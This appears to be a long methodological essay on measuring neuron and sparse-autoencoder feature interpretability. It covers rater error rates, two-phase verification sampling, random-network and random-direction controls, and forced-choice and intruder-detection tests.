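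When comparing architectures, having the same error rates in both models matters more than having low error rates. Of the first three raters in the table, the middling one shrinks a real difference least, with a *J* of 0.60 compared with 0.56. But this advantage is small compared with the error introduced by a threshold that works differently on the two models. In a comparison of SoLU with a baseline, for example, a rule that depends on how faint firings look is a bigger problem than one that is somewhat too strict for both models.

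Certifying a neuron means declaring its explanation reliable enough for other people to build on. False positives are the more serious error here, and a quick look provides too little evidence for certification, whatever the threshold. A positive verdict multiplies the odds that a neuron is interpretable by *Se*/(1 − *Sp*), which is 4 when sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) are both 0.8. If a quarter of neurons are interpretable, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57 per cent. Reaching a probability of 95 per cent would require multiplying the odds by 57, which at a sensitivity of 0.8 means a specificity of nearly 0.99.

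Three positive verdicts from different raters would multiply the odds by 64 and bring the probability to just over 95 per cent. That calculation is only valid if the raters make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they all look at the same top examples.

### Checking a random subsample of both verdicts

Researchers can estimate the error rates instead of guessing them by using two-stage sampling, in which they judge every neuron in the sample quickly and then study a random subset in depth. The subset has to include neurons that the raters rejected. Evans, Guttman and colleagues credit Bross with showing in 1954 that correcting an observed share requires both the false positive and the false negative rate. They credit Tenenbein with proposing in the 1970s to obtain these rates by this kind of double sampling.

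In an invented example, raters look quickly at 600 neurons and mark 240, or 40 per cent, as interpretable. Other researchers then verify 30 of the positive verdicts and 30 of the negative ones, ideally without knowing which are which.

| Quick verdict | Share of all neurons | Verified | Truly interpretable | Contribution to the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 24% |
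| Negative | 60% | 30 | 6 (20%) | 12% |

The estimated true share is 24 + 12, or 36 per cent. Its variance is the sum of the sampling error among the verified positives, the sampling error among the verified negatives, and a small term for the choice of the 600 neurons.

0.4² × (0.6 × 0.4)/30 + 0.6² × (0.2 × 0.8)/30 + (0.6 − 0.2)² × (0.4 × 0.6)/600 = 0.0033

The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 47 per cent. The same data give a sensitivity of 24/36, or 0.67, and a specificity of 48/64, or 0.75.

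Two shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Pooling the 60 verified neurons gives 24 out of 60, or 40 per cent, because positives make up half of that group but only 40 per cent of the full sample. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, call this distortion verification bias. Checking only the positives gives 24 per cent and misses every interpretable neuron that the raters rejected. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, notes that medical studies usually confirm only positive results. Interpretability researchers may be tempted to do the same, because a rejected neuron has no explanation to test.

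The verifiers also need to decide beforehand how to count a neuron like the invented date neuron, where the first explanation is wrong but another simple one is right. It should count towards the share of interpretable neurons, but not towards the number of raters' explanations that are correct.

In this example, the quick verdicts improve the estimate only modestly. Verifying 60 randomly chosen neurons without any quick looks would give a standard error of 6.2 points. Reaching 5.7 points this way would take about 71 neurons, so the 600 quick looks save about 11 verifications. At one to two minutes each, the quick looks take 10 to 20 hours, so they are worthwhile only if a verification takes more than one or two hours. If they had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, they would lower the standard error to 4.0 points and save about 80 verifications.

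Similarly, *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) finds that efficiency does not always justify two-phase designs in medical studies, but that they may be worthwhile when researchers also need to find cases for a second study. Interpretability researchers often want both an estimate of the overall share of interpretable neurons and a list of neurons to examine next.

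### Combining the two sets of verdicts

The choice of formula matters almost as much as the choice of neurons to verify. Researchers who use language models to grade other models have recently compared formulas, because they too have many quick verdicts and few careful ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator with error rates estimated from a verified set. Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the average error in the verified set from the apparent share. In the example, an estimated 16 per cent of all neurons are false positives and 12 per cent are false negatives, so the result is again 40 − 16 + 12 = 36 per cent.

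*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same invented raters, with 60 of the 600 neurons chosen at random for verification, regardless of their quick verdicts.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Verified neurons only | 6.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 60 | 14.8 points |
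| Prediction-powered inference | 7.1 points |
| Average of the verified rates among positives and negatives | 5.7 points |

With raters this inaccurate, the first two ways of using the quick verdicts give worse estimates than ignoring them. Rogan–Gladen does badly because it divides the uncertainty in the estimated error rates by a *J* of only 0.42. Chen and colleagues prove that the last method, used in the two-stage example, is the most precise possible for large samples of yes-or-no verdicts. PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, matches its precision by relying less on the quick verdicts when they are inaccurate.

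Rogan–Gladen was also less precise on real data. Chen and colleagues had language models predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and used human choices for a tenth of the comparisons to correct the results. The 90 per cent confidence intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for the efficient methods. The Rogan–Gladen formula still shows most clearly how errors distort a share, but the weighted average is simpler and more precise for a study that has verified its own neurons.

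### When no verdict is certain

Two-stage sampling assumes that deep verification is always right. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that ignoring false positives in the standard test makes the new test's false negative rate look too high. If verifiers wrongly accept a neuron that a quick rater rightly rejected, the rejection is counted as a false negative.

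Hui and Walter showed that error rates can be estimated without a perfect test. Researchers apply two imperfect tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of disease. Each person has one of four possible pairs of results. Because the shares of the four pairs add up to 1, each population gives three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the true share of people with the disease in each population. Such models are called latent class models because each person's true class is hidden.

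Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. The model put the true share of people with the disease at 2.7 per cent in the school district and 71.7 per cent in the sanatorium study, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture found similar miss rates of 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. This comparison could check only the false negatives, since all the patients had the disease.

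For neurons, the two tests could be two raters and the two populations could be a baseline and a SoLU model. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) sets out the assumptions this would require. Each rater's error rates must be the same in both models, which is doubtful when one of them is a SoLU model. The raters' errors must also be independent once we know whether a neuron is truly interpretable. But if both raters see the same snippets, both will miss any counterexample that the snippets leave out.

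If two raters both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and make exactly the same mistakes, they agree about every neuron. The model then estimates that both are perfect, so its estimates equal the apparent shares of 35 and 60 per cent, when the real shares are 25 and 67 per cent. Raters who share only some of their mistakes cause a smaller error. Two raters who each err independently on 20 per cent of neurons should disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, of them. If they share enough mistakes to disagree on only 10 per cent, a calculation that assumes independence gives each an error rate of about 5 per cent rather than 20.

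Repeating a cheap test is attractive when its errors are independent. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) studies a design in which the same imperfect classifier judges some cases twice. In one example, the true share is 25 per cent, the error rates are 20 per cent and a perfect test costs 50 times as much as the cheap one. For the same budget, the best design using the perfect test has a standard error three times as large as that of the design that repeats the cheap test. This assumes that a case misclassified once is no more likely than any other to be misclassified again. When a neuron's top examples are misleading, a second rater will probably make the same mistake as the first.

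Adding a third rater does not necessarily expose the problem. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, examined dependent errors. Two observers who share mistakes appear more accurate than they are, and an independent third observer appears less accurate. A rater who looked for counterexamples could therefore appear to be the least accurate of the three.

Hui and Walter suggest using tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A comparable pair for neurons might be a person reading top examples and an experiment that overwrites the neuron's activation. Their errors would have less in common, but the two tests would also measure less similar properties. If a neuron had a clear theme but no effect on the output, they would give different results even if both were correct.

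## Control conditions: how often people see patterns that do not hold

Verifying a neuron in depth can take hours. A quicker way to learn about false positives is to use a control condition, in which raters look at material that should contain little or nothing to find. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran such controls on BERT, a language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). In a pilot, they had found clear meanings for many neurons with one dataset, but many of those meanings disappeared with a second.

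### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

BERT converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron. They computed embeddings for 624,712 sentences from four text collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they chose, they took the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in a given collection.

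They mixed these sets with two kinds of control. For the first, a random direction, they replaced the single neuron with a randomly weighted sum of all 768 and again took the ten highest-scoring sentences. For the second, they drew ten sentences at random from a corpus. Two of six annotators judged each set. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were looking at top examples or random text. A pattern was any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a military topic or unusual length.

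| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found one | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

Top examples clearly have more in common than random text. But the annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, and those patterns covered as many sentences.

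The patterns for neuron 221 changed with the corpus. On Quora, its top examples included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, they were sentences about a football stadium, an air battle and a record contract that all began with a date. In the novels, they described people pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who had seen only one corpus could have written a confident explanation that did not hold in the next. Across the corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing.

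### Why one neuron shows several themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's embeddings and the annotators themselves.

Each corpus covers a narrow range of English. The four corpora formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the embeddings, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences that activate a neuron most on Quora therefore come from a different region of the embedding space than those that activate it most in novels, and may be about different things. The corpus also affected whether people saw a pattern. Both annotators found one in only 5 of the 12 sets of top examples from novels, compared with 42 of the 46 from the other three corpora.

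This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the patterns to local coherence, BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. Suppose a cluster of sentences about song lyrics happens to lie at the far edge of the space in some direction. Those sentences will be the top examples for that direction even if song-related content doesn't raise the activation elsewhere. The annotators see a real resemblance between the sentences and mistake it for the reason the sentences score highly.

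To test this, the researchers compared how similar a set's top examples were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the full space. They scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They concluded that the patterns come mainly from local geometry. The result shows that local coherence contributes, but scores this close to zero are weaker evidence that it accounts for most of the effect.

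A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. These outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed them, and even when they removed the most distant 10 per cent.

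The remaining cause is annotator error. One of the six annotators reported about 0.6 patterns per set and another 1.6. A difference this large suggests that some of the reported patterns depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

### What the 14 per cent measures

The 14 per cent figure is how often two people both reported a pattern in ten random sentences from one corpus. It is not the false positive rate of a quick judgement, because it counts only cases where both people reported a pattern, and some of those patterns were probably real. Several random sentences from Wikipedia, for example, may well concern history or geography. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the figure as a sign that each corpus leans towards certain topics.

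For a single annotator, the rate was much higher. The two annotators agreed on a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets and split on 11, which makes 19 positive verdicts out of 58, or 33 per cent. If two people each independently said yes to a third of the sets, both would say yes to about 11 per cent and they would disagree on about 44 per cent. The observed 14 and 38 per cent are fairly close to these figures, so the annotators' agreement about random text was little better than chance.

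A false positive also requires a neuron that is truly uninterpretable, and the top examples of such a neuron are extreme cases that often lie close together, rather than a random sample of text. Random directions involve the same kind of selection, which makes them the more relevant control and the more damaging one. The Rogan–Gladen formula would imply that most of the BERT neurons were interpretable if the false positive rate were 14 per cent, but that none were if it were 82 per cent.

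The 82 per cent figure may overstate the false positive rate, because a random direction may partly line up with something the model represents, in which case some of its patterns would hold up. The result still undermines the common inference that a neuron is a meaningful unit because its top examples share a theme. If an arbitrary mixture of neurons yields a theme as readily as a single neuron, a shared theme is not evidence for that conclusion.

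The SoLU raters in 2022 required a pattern to fit 80 per cent of the examples, while Bolukbasi's annotators needed only three matching sentences out of ten. The patterns Bolukbasi's annotators found for neurons covered 6.8 sentences on average, so many would have failed the 80 per cent threshold. Patterns in random text covered only five on average, so that threshold would probably have removed nearly all of them. It would have been less useful for separating neurons from random directions, whose patterns covered as many sentences as those for neurons.

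### How far the BERT result extends

The samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the random-sentence rate runs from about 5 to 31 per cent. The interval for the difference between neurons and random directions runs from a 19-point advantage for neurons to a 22-point advantage for random directions, so a moderate difference either way could have gone unnoticed.

There may also have been fewer than 25 different neurons. The counts for the four corpora add up to 25, which suggests that each set is for one neuron on one corpus. But comparing a neuron's pattern across corpora requires looking at the same neuron on more than one corpus. If some of the 25 sets share a neuron, they are not independent, and the intervals above are too narrow.

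The study also examined a different kind of neuron from those in the SoLU ratings. Elhage and colleagues rated neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks, whose outputs come from an activation function. That function acts on the neurons themselves rather than on mixtures of them, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to have meanings. The numbers in BERT's final embedding don't come from such a function, so it is less surprising that they behave like random mixtures. These numbers also describe a whole sentence, whereas the SoLU raters could see which tokens had made a neuron fire. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed that the illusion also occurs earlier in BERT, but they did not run the full experiment there.

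A later study of BERT avoided choosing a corpus. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) sampled 924 neurons from all 12 layers. For each neuron, they adjusted a random input in small steps to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron. These inputs did not closely resemble any word. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, on a scale where "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67 and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15.

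Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single BERT neurons do not represent words. This fits the 2021 result, but it is weak evidence about how the neurons behave on ordinary text. The optimised inputs lie in a part of the input space that contains no words. The experiment also used one word at a time, so it could not have found a neuron that responds to a type of sentence.

### Networks that have learned nothing

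Random directions in BERT are still directions in a trained network. A more extreme control uses a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this control to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that researchers should test interpretability findings against explicit alternative hypotheses and report how uncertain the findings are. A network with random weights is one such alternative, though the paper considers ruling it out "a low bar".

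Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoder features. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
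- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings that represent each token at the input and output;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each input token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They trained autoencoders on layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of web text, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, then used that explanation to judge which highlighted tokens had made the feature fire.

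In many settings, the trained and randomised models scored similarly, while the version with noise as input scored much worse. Using ten times as much text on two of the models gave qualitatively similar results. An evaluator who looked only at average scores could therefore have mistaken a random network for one full of interpretable features.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as features came to respond to more abstract properties, but in randomised models it generally stayed low. All nine example features that the paper prints from the three untrained or randomised versions fire on a single word or fragment, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". A random network can produce such features because the same token always enters it as the same numbers, and the random layers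 preserve some trace of them.

For one of the nine features, the language model missed a simple pattern. The top examples contain "Stark", in Starkville, the name of a lighting company and Tony Stark, but the model explained the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Rejecting the feature because this explanation is wrong would have been a false negative, since a simple correct explanation exists.

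"Fires on the word 'papers'" may be an accurate explanation of a feature in a random network. If so, accepting it is not a false positive by the definition used here for neurons, so this control cannot measure false positives just by counting accepted explanations. The mistake is to treat a high share of explainable features as evidence that the network has learned those concepts. The failure in the BERT study was different, because the explanation did not hold when the corpus changed.

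In an early version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that sparse autoencoders provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, they concluded only that high average scores are not enough to show that features reflect learned computation. Critics had said something similar. In replies to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to explain and score. Another quoted Leo Gao, who has helped develop sparse autoencoders. Gao blamed the evaluation method and bet that features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse".

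According to the same discussion, Anthropic tried the control in 2023 on a one-layer model. Its researchers found that many of the features from random weights fired on a single token, but they could not make much sense of the others. The inspection was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that people can tell trained networks from random ones if they consider what the explanations are about as well as whether they fit.

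### Replications and variations in 2026

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and also found high explanation scores for a random network. They proposed training several autoencoders from different random starting points and checking which features recur. In their main experiment on the trained GPT-2, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of recurring in another autoencoder. Features from the random network did not recur, despite their high scores.

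Within the trained network, the features that almost never came back mostly had explanations about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their explanations, compared with 11 per cent for features that came back almost every time. However, Gerasimov and colleagues do not treat the unstable features as mere noise, because as a group these features occupied much the same part of the activation space in each run.

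Other methods find far less in a random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features directly in the dimensions of three models, without an autoencoder. When the weights were randomised, the same procedure found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in Mistral 7B. A separate open-ended search of the random networks produced one candidate in 600 attempts, a jumble of tokens that included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

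Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they kept the direction that each feature writes back into the model close to a random starting point. Its features had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Unlike in the random-direction result from BERT, training the autoencoder still determined which inputs made each feature fire.

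A closer parallel is Korznikov and colleagues' version with a frozen encoder, in which a random direction determines what each feature responds to. Only about 30 per cent of those features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. The test included 50 passages on which the feature fired and 50 on which it did not. Bolukbasi's annotators saw only top examples and could not tell random directions from neurons. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast is what one would expect if counterexamples help to expose false patterns. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of sparse autoencoders.

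The choice of measure matters for image models too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores based on matching features to labelled concepts were much lower for both controls. Another measure barely changed, and the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on a third.

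### Does more varied text solve the problem?

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. If the illusion they found came from narrow corpora, a large, varied corpus would mostly remove it. Neither approach can help with the single-token features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks using broad web text, because an explanation such as "the word 'papers'" is equally true in any corpus.

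For the BERT illusion, the best support for the reply comes from word counts. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided a corpus's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. They tested 915 words that were reasonably frequent in all four corpora. In a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 7 to 11 per cent did so in any two corpora, 3 to 4 per cent in any three and 1.9 per cent in all four.

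Checking more corpora therefore eliminates most of the trends that look convincing in one. Chance alone does not explain those that remain, since about 1.6 per cent of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with about 0.06 per cent expected if the trends were unrelated. But these are trends in single words, not human judgements. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would have people rate the same neurons on a narrow corpus and a varied one to see how many explanations hold on both.

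Pooling the corpora may also hide the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one corpus with its ten highest in another, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten activations from one corpus were higher than any of the ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would contain sentences from only one corpus. The rater would see a single consistent theme and nothing of what the neuron does on the other corpus. Looking at each corpus separately avoids this, but with four corpora it requires four quick looks per neuron.

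## Forced-choice tests of how well people predict a neuron

In a forced-choice test, a participant sees some inputs that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then predicts which of two new inputs activates it more. The participant doesn't have to put the concept into words. Each prediction is scored as right or wrong against the network's activations, and someone who has understood nothing will be right half the time. By contrast, a rater who reports seeing a theme in a neuron's top examples can't be wrong about having seen it, and checking whether the theme holds takes further work.

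The format also removes the effect of each rater's own threshold for calling a neuron interpretable. The lenient and strict raters imagined earlier would call 48 and 24 per cent of the same neurons interpretable. In a forced choice, both would pick the better match, so their scores should be the same. A researcher who wants to count interpretable units still needs a cut-off, such as 75 per cent correct, but can state it and apply it to every unit. The 80 per cent rule in the SoLU study, by contrast, left each rater to decide which firings fitted.

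### Photographs against synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied this test to the inner layers of InceptionV1 to find out how useful feature visualisations are. These are synthetic images that a program adjusts step by step until they excite a unit as strongly as possible. As a baseline, the researchers used the real photographs that excite the unit most.

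InceptionV1 applies each of its detectors at every position in an image. The researchers averaged a detector's activations over all positions and treated the average as the activation of a single "unit", whose activation participants had to predict. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, with two new photographs between them. They had unlimited time and learned the right answer after each choice.

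In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs as references, 82 per cent with synthetic images, and close to half the time with no references. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, the share of answers they know is twice their accuracy minus one, or 84 per cent for photographs and 64 per cent for synthetic images.

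A second experiment, with 80 units, compared 10 experts with 13 lay people and found no significant difference between them. Participants were right 73 per cent of the time when they had a single strongly activating photograph as a reference, and 91 per cent when they had nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Some participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, and the SoLU raters had no weakly activating examples to look at.

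These figures are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues designed the test to get the best performance possible. In each pair, the strongly activating photograph came from the top 110 of 50,000 and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20.

The way researchers display a unit can also make it look uninterpretable. For one unit, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references, but nine did with photographs. Another unit showed the reverse pattern. Using only one kind of reference would have produced a false negative for one of these units, although ten responses per unit is a small sample.

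### Which part of the picture matters

Predicting which of two very different photographs excites a unit is easier than knowing what in the photograph excites it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could do the harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

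People who saw reference images of any kind were right 66 to 68 per cent of the time. People who saw none were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because they knew from ordinary pictures that a patch over the main object is a better guess than a patch over the sky. The references therefore added only six to eight points, and performance on this task should be measured from 60 per cent rather than 50.

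Most of these participants were online workers, but that probably doesn't explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the earlier test online, on some of the same units, and again found photographs more helpful than synthetic images. The two authors who took the occlusion test did about as well as the online workers.

### Nine vision models and no gain from scale

A larger network has more units, so fewer features should have to share one, and its units might be easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each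 unit. Their published dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

With photographs as references, participants were right on about 80 per cent of trials, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Models that classified images more accurately were no easier to predict. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for all seven models tested with both.

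The participants were paid online workers, some of whom might have clicked at random, so Zimmermann and colleagues set several checks. They accepted only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. They then discarded anyone who:

- needed too many attempts to get the practice trials right;
- missed more than one of five easy "catch" trials hidden among the 40 real ones;
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions;
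- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500;
- chose the image in the same position more than 90 per cent of the time.

Of 133,310 trials, 76,000 (57 per cent) passed the checks. None of the checks uses a person's accuracy on the real trials, so they did not select people by their scores. The catch trials alone would not have been enough, because someone guessing at random gets at least four out of five right 19 per cent of the time.

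The study gives much more precise estimates for models than for single units. With 30 responses and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error for one unit is 7 percentage points. If people were guessing about a unit, they would get 20 or more of the 30 trials right about one time in twenty. Anyone who used the dataset to pick out individual interpretable units would therefore include some that scored well by luck.

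### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on using such extreme photographs. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on far more images, they kept the same references but drew the strongly activating photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and made the weakly activating one less extreme to match.

Accuracy fell sharply at the first step and kept falling, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs do. With synthetic references, accuracy on the harder pairs was close to chance. The size of the fall was only weakly related to the unit's original score, so a high score on the original test did not mean that accuracy would hold up on harder pairs.

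The harder test may be unfair if a unit's very strongest activations form a separate group with its own trigger, because the references would then illustrate one behaviour and the questions would test another. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, so they concluded that the easy and hard photographs probably belonged to the same regime. This is weak evidence, because two triggers of overlapping strength would also merge into one hump.

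Accuracy may fall because a photograph at the 85th percentile contains a faint or partial version of the right feature, which people could miss even if they had the right concept. So the fall doesn't prove that the units have second meanings either. But the 80 per cent figure clearly doesn't measure how well people understand a unit's behaviour in general.

### A similarity score in place of people

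The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), using DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are.

For each new photograph *q*, they compute its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call this difference Δ(*q*). If *q*⁺ is the photograph that really does activate the unit more and *q*⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

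*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a scaling constant, fitted to 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. Suppose *q*⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. The differences are 0.20 and −0.05, so *q*⁺ is the better match and *p* is above one half. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such trials.

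Across models, the correlation between average machine and human scores was 0.98. Across single units it was 0.80, and random variation in the human responses would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers also used the machine scores to predict human results in advance. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had yet tested, and recruited 236 people to judge them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and their results on randomly chosen units fell in between.

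Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Average scores per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Better classifiers tended to score lower. The nine-model study had been too small to detect this relationship for photographs. Wider layers scored somewhat higher, as one would expect if extra units reduce the need for features to share units.

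Such small differences between models warrant some caution. People have judged units from only a few of the 835 models, so the ranking depends on DreamSim predicting human choices equally well for the rest. If DreamSim slightly overestimated the scores of one family of models, those models could move far up the ranking, because all the scores fall within 11 points of each other.

The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score was above chance before training began, when many units depended heavily on colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the model became better at classifying. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A unit can be easy to predict because it does something trivial, as with the random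 language models in the previous section.

### Finding the odd snippet out

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a related task, called intruder detection, to score sparse autoencoder features in language models. The rater sees five 32-token snippets, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the intruder that does not. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. For a feature that responds to units of measurement, the four might mention kilograms, grams, tons and seconds, while the intruder is about walking a dog.

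In intruder detection, a feature counts as interpretable if people can tell the inputs that activate it from those that do not. Unlike automated explanation scores, this test needs no written explanation, so a badly worded one can't lower a feature's score.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human raters and found the intruder 64 per cent of the time on 105 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. Their accuracy was above 80 per cent for a third of the features and below 30 per cent for one in seven. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer on 55 per cent of all trials and would have scored about 78 per cent in a choice between two. That is close to the result for vision models, although the tasks differ in other ways. For example, Paulo and Belrose drew their snippets from the whole range of a feature's activations, and they found the intruder more often, 78 per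 cent of the time, for the strongest tenth.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, did the same task, and its scores for the features correlated at 0.83 with the human ones. It generally found features less interpretable than people did. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each person saw only three to five trials per feature. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, and its scores agreed much less with the human ones.

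A cheaper method compares the snippets' embeddings, much as DreamSim does for images. In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose used an off-the-shelf embedding model, whose scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder detection. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they fine-tuned a larger model for the task. The improved method still depends partly on written explanations, because they fine-tuned the model on features that had already scored well on explanation-based tests.

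Avoiding explanations did not always bring the scores closer to human judgement, either. In fuzzing, one of the older tests, a language model reads a written explanation of a feature and judges whether the highlighted tokens in a snippet activate it. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores, about the same as for the two new methods.

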